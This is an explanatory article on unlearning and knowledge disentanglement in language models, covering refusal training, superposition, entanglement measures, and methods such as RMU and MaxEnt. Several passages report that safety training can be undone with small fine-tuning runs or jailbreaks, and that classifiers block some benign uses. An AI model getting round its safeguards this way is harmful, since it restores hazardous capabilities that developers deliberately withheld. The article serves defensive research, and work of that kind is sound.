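# Separating Harmful from Useful Knowledge Inside Language Models

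## Background: what a language model stores and why removing part of it is hard

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and in learning to predict that text, the network picks up much of the knowledge the text contains. Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, such as knowledge of virology or software vulnerabilities. Researchers in knowledge disentanglement study whether a model's dangerous knowledge can be separated from its useful knowledge inside the network, so that a developer could remove one and keep the other. This is hard partly because ordinary training does not set aside a separate region of the network for each subject.

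### How a network stores what it learns

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers that determine this calculation, called parameters or weights, stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for each prompt. Knowledge about measles is therefore always stored in the parameters, but the activations reflect it only when the text relates to measles.

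Most current models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds to that vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can include information about the noun it refers to. The other part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the vector in proportion to the result.

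In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small research models with 254 million parameters and 16 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 4,096 MLP neurons, so each model stores what it learned from about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in 512 heads and roughly 65,000 neurons. Ordinary training does not require a model to store different topics separately.

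Training adjusts the parameters so that the predictions improve. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log\frac{1}{q_1(\theta)} + \log\frac{1}{q_2(\theta)} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{q_T(\theta)}\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $q_i(\theta)$ is the probability that the model, given the tokens before position $i$, assigned to the token that did come there. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.69; one to which it gave 0.01 contributes 4.6. Researchers use the loss on a body of text as a rough gauge of what the model knows about its subject. If the loss on biology articles rises by 0.4, the model now gives the correct tokens about two thirds of the probability it gave them before, taking the geometric average. The gauge is only rough, because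 predicting a sentence about a laboratory procedure is a good deal easier than helping someone carry the procedure out.

For each batch of text, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An article on viruses therefore changes parameters that the network also uses for contract law, and the next article on contract law changes them again. Nobody chooses which parameters store the knowledge about viruses. Researchers call two bodies of knowledge entangled when they share representations, processing steps or parameters.

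Developers first run this procedure on a vast general corpus, a stage called pretraining, and then on much smaller collections chosen for a specific purpose, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helps turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers usually also teach the assistant to refuse some instructions at this stage.

### Why refusals and filters leave the knowledge in place

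The same knowledge can serve both useful and harmful purposes. Knowing how a virus enters human cells can help a vaccine developer block it or an attacker make entry easier. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the maintainer patch it or an intruder break in. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses virology and cybersecurity to set out what a solution would have to do. It would have to restrict the dual-use capability as narrowly as possible, let trusted users keep it, and leave the model's performance on every other task unchanged.

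Developers today mostly rely on refusal training and classifiers to prevent harmful use. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. According to Anthropic, these layers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". This is obvious for classifiers, which sit outside the network. Refusal training does change the weights, but attempts to reverse it provide evidence that the knowledge remains. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Stephen Casper, writing as scasper, 2023) collects several studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training with a little more fine-tuning, in one case with as few as ten examples. Ten examples cannot teach a network chemistry or programming, so the model must already have had the knowledge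 behind whatever it could do afterwards.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that training on demonstrations or human preferences mainly suppresses capabilities, and that stronger elicitation methods can still bring them out.

Some current products use this arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone may use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it reserves for vetted users, as two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have identical weights and differ in their safeguards around biology and cybersecurity. All the knowledge about viruses stored in Mythos 5.1 is therefore also in Fable 5.1, with safeguards restricting access to it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public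 system of the preceding version passed certain risky requests to a weaker model instead of answering them. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some benign and borderline uses because it has chosen a wide safety margin.

### Facts, skills and dispositions

People who talk about removing "dangerous knowledge" from a model may mean facts, skills or dispositions. Facts include which city the Eiffel Tower is in and what ingredients a compound contains. Skills include debugging a program and planning an experiment. Dispositions include the model's readiness for harmful compliance, which means producing a harmful answer when someone asks for one. Casper made much the same division in 2023, and there is no reason to expect one answer about separability to hold for all three.

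Facts look like the easiest thing to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that knowledge typically consists of localized pieces of information, while capabilities arise from many pieces working together, possibly across domains, and so are spread more widely through the parameters. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for a skill such as finding exploitable bugs, which draws on reading code, reasoning about it and knowing how computers work, all of which honest users need too.

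*The case for unlearning that removes information from llm* argues the opposing view that most skills depend on information, so removing the information removes the skill. For example, nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax. This example favours the argument because Python's syntax is specific to Python. If a harmful skill depends on information that many harmless skills also use, removing that information would remove those skills too.

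Dispositions can come apart from knowledge altogether. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes an experiment on three code-writing models whose refusals had broken down after fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell harmful requests from benign ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. In the late layers the AUC stayed above 0.97 after the harmful fine-tuning, and across all layers the curves nearly overlapped with those of the original models. The information that a request was harmful was still there, but it no longer led reliably to a refusal. (The probes tested whether the network registers harmfulness. They did not test whether it holds the hazardous facts themselves.)

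A model's hazardous knowledge and its refusal behaviour are not fully independent, however. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on hazardous questions, varying the share of correct answers in the training data from 30% to 100% across five levels, with five runs at each level and the refusal data held fixed. The models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless questions on neighbouring topics. The correlation was moderate (a Spearman coefficient of 0.54, or 0.68 when the training answers were longer free text), but it suggests that removing hazardous knowledge may also weaken a model's judgement about what to refuse. Barez and colleagues had already argued on theoretical grounds that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them.

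A model's behaviour is a poor guide to which of these properties has changed. A model may decline to answer because it does not know the answer or because it has learned not to give it, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats these as two behaviours that need separate training data. In that paper, teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially damaged general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* guesses that tendencies such as deceptiveness will be harder to separate from general capability than facts are. Some researchers now test the removal of knowledge and tendencies separately, as in *RepSelect*, which targets biohazardous knowledge and abusive tendencies.

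### What successful removal would look like

Before removing knowledge from a model, a developer has to specify what should go. The forget set is data that represents what the model should not know, and the retain set is data that represents what it should keep. Adjacent knowledge is benign knowledge close to the forget set, and it usually shows damage from removal first. For their Wikipedia models, Wybitul and colleagues used a forget set of every article that a topic classifier had marked as biology, about 3.7% of the training tokens. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment were adjacent. Culture, geography, history and the remaining sciences made up the retain set.

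The retain set is always a sample, because the model should keep "everything else" it knows, as *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* puts it, and nobody can list all of that. A method can therefore under-forget, leaving target facts that come back when someone rephrases the question, or over-forget, removing related facts that the model should keep.

The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget data and is otherwise unchanged. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state this formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, and $R = D \setminus F$ everything that remains. Training involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so training on $R$ yields a distribution over possible models and not one particular model. Unlearning is exact when the altered model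 $\Theta'$ has the same distribution as a model $\Theta_R$ trained from scratch on $R$, and approximate when

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ here denotes a distribution and not a loss, and $\tau$ is the difference one is prepared to tolerate. Researchers may compare parameters or behaviour. In either case the comparison is with retraining, which meets the ideal by construction: a network that never received the forget data cannot owe anything to it.

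A model retrained without the unwanted data also provides a standard for how much forgetting is enough. A model that has never read a biology article can still predict many of the words in one, using grammar and what it learned about medicine or chemistry. Wybitul and colleagues therefore stopped each unlearning run soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology, because they reasoned that any further rise reflects general damage. Yoon and colleagues point out that on some benchmarks a model can get a perfect score for forgetting by refusing every question on a subject, even though the retrained model would get some answers partly right.

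*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining without the unwanted data the gold standard, but says it takes a prohibitive amount of computation for modern language models. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) describes an older workaround, which is to split the training data among several models and retrain only those that received the records in question. This helps with a handful of records, but much less with a subject like virology, which would appear in every share of the data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that for large models the retrained version cannot serve as a direct reference. Researchers who want the comparison have to work at a scale where retraining is feasible, using small networks or invented material. The TOFU benchmark, for example, consists of questions about fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model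 on this material and then try to remove what it learned.

### From deleting records to removing capabilities

The retraining standard came out of privacy work. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) traces the standard, that a model should behave as though it had never seen the data, to Cao and Yang in 2015. Since then, the typical request has come from a person who wants a company to delete their records, so the forget set is a definite list. Hazardous capabilities have no such list. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, and they answer that this is a policy question that no dataset can settle. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset. Retraining can also remove all influence of the forget set and still leave a dangerous model if the remaining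 data is enough to produce the capability.

Casper's post of December 2023 was an early attempt to apply the idea to safety. He argued that fine-tuning supervises what a model does but not what it knows, so harmful abilities from pretraining survive and can resurface. He proposed to "scope" models, either passively, by leaving them incapable of anything outside their intended use, or actively, by removing particular abilities. The appeal was that removing a capability prevents the failures that depend on it, including those nobody foresaw. By his standard, a model scoped against bioterrorism should withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and fine-tuning on small amounts of dual-use biology, and should still pass a school-leaving biology exam. He also warned that careful selection of training data might disappoint, because models could learn harmful things from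 data that looks benign, and models trained on too narrow a range of data might not be capable enough to be worth using.

Barez and colleagues, including Casper, were more guarded in their January 2025 survey of open problems. They kept both aims, that the model should lose the knowledge in the forget set and perform as before on unrelated tasks, but judged privacy to be the most viable application and capability control much harder. Their main reason was that a model may rebuild a removed synthesis route or hacking technique from chemistry or programming knowledge that it should keep. Anthropic leaves the question open in its post, warning that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two without damage.

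## What it means for knowledge to be entangled, and how it is measured

Researchers use "entangled" for several relationships between two bodies of knowledge, and a model's knowledge can be entangled in one sense but not in another. The term entered machine learning through research on images, years before researchers tried to remove virology knowledge from language models. Some findings from that earlier research still apply.

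### Disentangled representations

A photograph of a chair depends on the chair's shape, its material and the position of the light. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, called these influences factors of variation. A network receives only pixels, in which the factors interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They wanted networks to learn disentangled representations (activations computed from an input), which represent each factor separately. A face recognizer that is merely invariant to lighting has discarded the information about lighting, whereas a disentangled one keeps it separate from the rest. Because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need, they advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical.

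According to *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), if a network kept its factors separate, a new observation would change only the parts of the model that involve the relevant factors. A developer who wants to delete one subject also needs to be able to change one part of the model without affecting the others.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. Their example is a grid on which a single object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each of these transformations alters one property of the object and leaves the others as they were. Together the transformations form a group $G$, a set of reversible operations that one can combine, and this group splits into three subgroups, one for each property. A representation is disentangled with respect to a split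 $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$ if its vector space divides into independent subspaces, $Z = Z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus Z_n$, such that

$$g \cdot (z_1, \dots, z_n) = (g_1 \cdot z_1, \dots, g_n \cdot z_n).$$

Under this definition, changing the colour changes only the colour subspace. A subspace can have several dimensions and any choice of axes, so a network may encode colour as a single hue or as amounts of red, green and blue.

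Whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on the chosen split. The same grid world may also be split into subgroups that mix colour with position, and a representation that follows such a split would count as disentangled but be of little use. Some properties cannot be separated under any representation. Rotations about the three axes, for example, cannot occupy independent subspaces, because turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order.

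*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows that unsupervised disentanglement, which means finding the right factors from unlabelled data alone, is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each normally distributed with variance 1, generate a set of images. The mixtures $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and a suitably adjusted process would generate exactly the same images from them. A learner that has only the images cannot tell which pair is the original. More generally, the paper proves that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor with every other and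 leave the distribution unchanged.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods and six measures of disentanglement. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

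The impossibility proof does not rule out separating dangerous knowledge in a language model, because the forget and retain sets are labels, made by someone who decided which articles count as biology. It does give a reason not to expect training without labels to produce the desired separation. Here too, calling a network "disentangled" means little without naming the two sets, because a network that keeps biology apart from history may still mix vaccine design with methods for making a pathogen more dangerous.

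The earlier work on images differs from unlearning in other ways. An object's colour can change without its position changing, but knowing much virology requires knowing a good deal of cell biology. The image researchers also studied how a network encodes properties of its current input and wanted it to keep all of that information, whereas unlearning researchers study knowledge stored in the parameters and want to remove some of it. A network could have a separate direction for "this text is about viruses" and still recall facts about viruses using weights that it also uses for many other topics.

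### Overlap in tasks, representations and parameters

Wybitul and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean sharing inside a trained network. Two capabilities can also overlap before any training, because the tasks themselves require the same sub-skills. For example, patching a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it.

Overlap between harmful and useful tasks limits what any edit to the network can achieve. Barez and colleagues warned that a model could rebuild a synthesis route from ordinary chemistry. If so, an edit would fail even if it removed every trace of the route from the weights.

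Two capabilities overlap in representation when the network produces similar activations for both, and they overlap in parameters when the network uses the same weights for both. These can come apart. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a layer with a 2×2 weight matrix maps the input for a biology text, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, to $(1,0)$ and the input for a history text, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, to $(0,1)$. The two subjects look perfectly separate in the outputs, which are perpendicular and have no nonzero coordinate in common, but the layer uses all four weights for both. Setting the top-left weight to zero changes the biology output to $(0.5, 0)$ and the history output to $(-0.5, 1)$, so an edit aimed at biology also corrupts history.

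Two subjects can also share a pattern in the model's activations without sharing any weights. Suppose that one neuron responds only to biology, another responds only to history, and both add the same pattern to the vector that later layers receive. A developer can delete the biology neuron without touching the history neuron, but erasing the shared pattern from the activations will damage the model's knowledge of both subjects.

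Two tasks can require the same skills even when separate parameters perform them. A company could train one network to patch software and another to attack it, with no shared weights, and then delete the attacking network. The remaining network would still be able to read code and spot flaws, which may be most of what an attacker needs.

Entanglement also differs from localization, which concerns where in the parameters a piece of knowledge is stored. A fact might be highly localized, stored in just ten neurons, while those neurons also help to store thousands of other facts. Deleting them would remove the fact and much else, so knowing where a fact is stored is not always enough to remove it cleanly. Another fact might have small contributions in every layer, all along directions that nothing else uses. That fact is not entangled, and a precise enough edit could remove it without affecting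 others.

### Superposition and the cost of erasing a direction

A network is under strong pressure to reuse its parts. Bengio, Courville and Vincent compared one-hot and distributed representations. In a one-hot representation, each category has its own unit, so the number of distinguishable inputs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In a distributed representation, several units are active together and each helps to represent many concepts, so the number of distinguishable inputs can grow exponentially with the number of active units. This reuse makes distributed representations efficient, but it also makes it hard to delete one concept without affecting others.

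Networks can store more features than a representation has dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. The models that Wybitul and colleagues trained use vectors with 1,024 entries, which allow at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but Wikipedia contains far more than 1,024 things worth keeping track of. A network can fit more features in if their directions are slightly off perpendicular, so that each one interferes a little with the others. The interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once. For example, a passage about measles rarely involves contract law, so an overlap between those two directions hardly matters during training.

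It matters more when someone tries to erase one of them. Let $f$ be a unit vector for a feature that a developer wants to forget and $r$ a unit vector for a feature worth retaining, with cosine $c = f \cdot r$. Projecting out $f$ means subtracting from every activation vector its component along $f$. The retain feature becomes

$$r' = r - (f \cdot r)\,f, \qquad \|r'\|^2 = 1 - c^2,$$

so the projection removes a fraction $c^2$ of its squared length. At $c = 0.1$, an angle of about 84°, the loss is 1%. At $c = 0.7$, about 46°, it is 49%.

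Because the cosine is squared, erasing one direction does little damage to another that overlaps it slightly. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a squared cosine of about 0.001 on average, so erasing one would remove about 0.1% of the other's squared length. But a body of knowledge is unlikely to occupy a single direction, and erasing 100 random dimensions out of 1,024 would remove about 10% of a typical feature's squared length. The directions for related subjects are also unlikely to be random with respect to each other. Features for viral infection and vaccination, for example, may point in similar directions because the same texts activate both. Checking this would require recovering the individual directions from a trained model, which tools such as sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

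Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, turned this geometry into a theorem about classifiers. They considered a network that converts an input into a feature vector $z$ and then computes a score for each class with a linear map, the head. Some classes are to be forgotten. The directions along which those classes differ from one another span a subspace $\mathcal{U}_F$, and the head's weight vectors for the retained classes span another, $\mathcal{S}_R$. An eraser succeeds, by their criterion, if no linear classifier can tell the forgotten classes apart better than chance. They defined retain cost as the average squared change that the eraser causes in the scores of the retained classes, summed over those classes. (This differs from the retain cost of a language model, which is a rise in loss.) The smallest possible cost for any fixed linear eraser is

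$$\min \mathrm{RC} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \cos^2\theta_i \,\rho_i .$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The $\rho_i$ measure how strongly the retained classes depend on each matching direction. With one direction to erase and one retained class of unit weight, the formula reduces to the $c^2$ of the example above. The formula gives zero only when the subspaces are perpendicular. This form of the theorem assumes that each class has a bell-shaped distribution of the same shape and that the retained features spread equally in all directions, though Cai and colleagues also derived a version without the second assumption.

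In tests on image classifiers for objects and faces and on a classifier that identifies speakers from their voices, using two network designs, the damage predicted by the formula closely matched the measured damage, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. In every case, the directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely inside the subspace that the head used for the retained ones. Erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions did far less damage, so the overlap caused the damage, not the number of dimensions erased.

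The floor applies only to an eraser that treats every input alike. Cai and colleagues avoided it with a gate, which applies the erasure mainly when the head's own scores indicate a forgotten class:

$$M(z) = z - g(z)\,P z,$$

where $P$ projects onto the erased subspace and $g(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. If the gate opened on every forget input and on no other, the retain cost would be zero. On the most entangled combination of dataset and network, the gate recovered up to 32.7 percentage points of accuracy on the retained classes, as measured by a newly trained linear classifier.

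None of these tests involved a language model. A language model has no short list of classes to forget, and its knowledge passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, so the formula does not give a lower bound on the damage from removing virology. The gate would also be a weak protection for a model with public weights, because it leaves the original network unchanged and anyone with the weights could run the network without the gate. In that respect, the gate is more like a classifier that screens prompts than like removal.

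### Comparing activations on forget and retain data

To measure overlap in a trained network, researchers usually run it on examples from the forget set and the retain set, record one activation vector per example, and compare the two clouds of points. Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple score for this in 2024. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, call it the Entanglement Score; Wybitul and colleagues call it the Variance Entanglement Score. For a retain set $R$ and a forget set $S$ it is

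$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\|\phi_j - \mu_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_S - \mu\|^2\right)},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the activation vector for example $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the means of the two clouds, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the points together. The numerator is the spread within the clouds and the denominator is the separation between their centres, so a higher score means more entanglement. If two equally large clouds on a line each have variance 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the score is 2. If the centres are 0.2 apart, it is 200.

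Because the denominator depends only on the centres, the score fails when two clouds differ in some other way. Suppose half the forget points lie near −1 and half near +1, while all the retain points lie near 0. The centres coincide, so the score is infinite, which would indicate complete entanglement, even though distance from zero separates the two sets perfectly.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can register such differences. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity between points, and compares the average similarity within each cloud with the average similarity across the two:

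$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x, x'$ are independent draws from one cloud and $y, y'$ from the other. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. A higher value means less entanglement. The result depends on the width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is far smaller than the distances between points, every point looks unlike every other; if it is far larger, all points look alike and only the centres matter. Wybitul and colleagues added up five Gaussian kernels with widths from 0.41 to 1.64, which reduces the dependence on any one choice.

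Zhao and colleagues computed both measures on the same image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They ranked the training images by how far their activations were from the overall centre and chose forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. The forget set with the most distant images was the least entangled.

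| Dataset and measure | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Entanglement Score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| CIFAR-10, MMD | 0.0515 | 0.0407 | 0.0284 |
| CIFAR-100, Entanglement Score | 964 | 2,831 | 3,877 |
| CIFAR-100, MMD | 0.018927 | 0.018921 | 0.018914 |

Both measures put the forget sets in the same order. On CIFAR-100, however, the Entanglement Score quadruples across the three forget sets while MMD falls by less than 0.1%. Judged by MMD alone, the three sets would seem about equally entangled. A poorly matched kernel width can make MMD this insensitive.

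The sliced Wasserstein distance needs no kernel. It projects both clouds onto a random direction $u$, which turns each into a set of numbers on a line, and calculates how far one set would have to move to become the other. It then averages over many directions:

$$\mathrm{SW}_2^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\int_0^1 \left(F_{P,u}^{-1}(q) - F_{Q,u}^{-1}(q)\right)^2 dq\right],$$

where $F_{P,u}^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the projected points of $P$ lie. For two samples of equal size, the integral amounts to sorting both lists of numbers, pairing them off in order and averaging the squared differences. Wybitul and colleagues used 512 random directions. A larger distance means less entanglement. The weakness of this measure is the averaging. A gap between the clouds along one direction out of 1,024 contributes only about a thousandth of its squared size, so two clouds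 can be close by this measure even though a classifier trained to look along the right direction would separate them easily.

All three measures describe activations, so they don't detect shared weights, as in the four-weight example. Wybitul and colleagues narrowed the measures further by using only final-layer activations and averaging them over all positions in a text, which left one vector for a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. Two passages with different vocabulary may get very different averages, even if the network used the same processing steps for both in its middle layers. The measures also lack a common scale, so Wybitul and colleagues reported only the logarithm of the ratio between each model's value and that of an ordinarily trained model.

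Every unlearning method that Zhao and colleagues tried performed worse on the forget sets their score rated as highly entangled than on the less entangled ones. Methods that teach the network wrong labels for the forget images did especially badly, probably because forcing a wrong label onto one image also changes the label the network gives to its near neighbours in the retain set. But the images' average memorization, meaning how much a model's success on an image depends on having trained on it, also rose from the low-entanglement set to the high-entanglement set, and Zhao and colleagues found that more memorized images are harder for most methods to unlearn. Their comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difficulty came from entanglement, which is why Wybitul and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the model.

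### The curve of retain cost against forgetting

A developer ultimately wants to know how much useful knowledge a model loses for a given amount of forgetting, and one can measure this from the outside. Take a model, apply an unlearning method, and record how far the loss rises on held-out forget data, $\Delta\ell_{\text{forget}}$, and on held-out retain data, $\Delta\ell_{\text{retain}}$. Then repeat with other settings of the method, such as a different learning rate. Each run gives a point. The useful points are those for which no other run forgot at least as much at a lower cost, and together they form the retain–forget curve, also called the Pareto frontier. Written as a function, the retain cost at a level of forgetting $a$ is

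$$C(a) = \min_{h}\left\{\Delta\ell_{\text{retain}}(h) : \Delta\ell_{\text{forget}}(h) \ge a\right\},$$

where $h$ ranges over the settings. A lower curve means cleaner separation. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method with five random seeds each, and compared models at $\Delta\ell_{\text{forget}} = 0.4$. They measured both rises from each model's own starting loss, because a model that was worse at biology to begin with would otherwise appear to have forgotten more.

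Reading the whole curve guards against an easy mistake. A method that barely changes the model will have almost no retain cost, and a method that wrecks the model will forget everything, so neither number means much without the other. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by combining everything into one "tug-of-war" score for classifiers,

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1 - d_S)(1 - d_R)(1 - d_{\text{test}}),$$

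where each $d$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set, on the forget, retain and test data respectively. An unlearned model that is off by 0.1 on all three scores 0.73. The single number is convenient for ranking methods, but it gives the same score to a model that forgot too little and one that damaged the retain set by the same amount. It also requires a retrained model, which is rarely affordable for a large language model.

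The curve depends on the unlearning method as well as on the model. Wybitul and colleagues found that one method did about a hundred times less damage than another to the knowledge meant to be kept, on the same models. A high curve may therefore mean that the knowledge is entangled or that the method is crude. To learn about the models themselves, researchers have to compare them using the same method.

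Averaging can also hide damage. If immunology makes up 1% of the retain tokens and its loss rises by 1.0 while everything else stays the same, the average retain loss rises by only 0.01, though the model now gives the correct tokens in immunology texts about a third of their former probability. Wybitul and colleagues therefore drew a separate curve for adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, that were never used as training data for unlearning. Forget loss, on the horizontal axis, is also an incomplete measure. It rises when the model predicts biology text less well, which can happen because the knowledge is gone or because the model merely no longer uses it, and a relearning test is needed to tell which.

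## Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without the unwanted data costs too much, so developers usually train the finished model a little further instead, which is called post-training unlearning. One part of the loss makes the model worse on the forget set, and another part limits how much it changes on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in what counts as "worse".

### Gradient ascent, RMU and MaxEnt

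The simplest method runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set while continuing it as usual on the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where both terms on the right are cross-entropy losses and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent. The method has no natural stopping point, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as the probability $p$ of the correct token approaches zero. In ordinary training the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it fades as the model improves. In gradient ascent the push gets stronger as the model forgets. A developer has to hold it back with $\alpha$ or stop early.

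Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations in the middle of the network and leaves the predictions out of the loss. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\right].$$

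Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector at one chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's vector for the same token. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The left-hand term pulls every activation on forget text towards the same meaningless point. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, activations on hazardous data "should be scrambled". The right-hand term keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

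Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and updated only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. An earlier version of their method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. They dropped the steering when they found that its benefit came from making the activations larger, which left the later layers unable to process them.

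Entropy-maximizing unlearning (MaxEnt) trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on forget text. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. MaxEnt raises $H$ on the forget set while a retain term preserves the rest. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a fixed target: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, training has nothing more to gain once the entropy reaches 10.8 and each token has a probability of 0.00002.

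A model retrained without virology would still predict many of the words in a virology paper, so training a model to give uniform predictions doesn't reproduce the behavior of one that never learned the subject. A network has to recognize virology to give uniform predictions on it and normal ones elsewhere, and it has to do the same to scramble its activations only on virology, as RMU requires. A network could satisfy either loss by learning to detect the subject and disrupt its own processing, with the facts still in the weights.

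### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues tested RMU on a benchmark they built to measure hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost over $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the most hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A model that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

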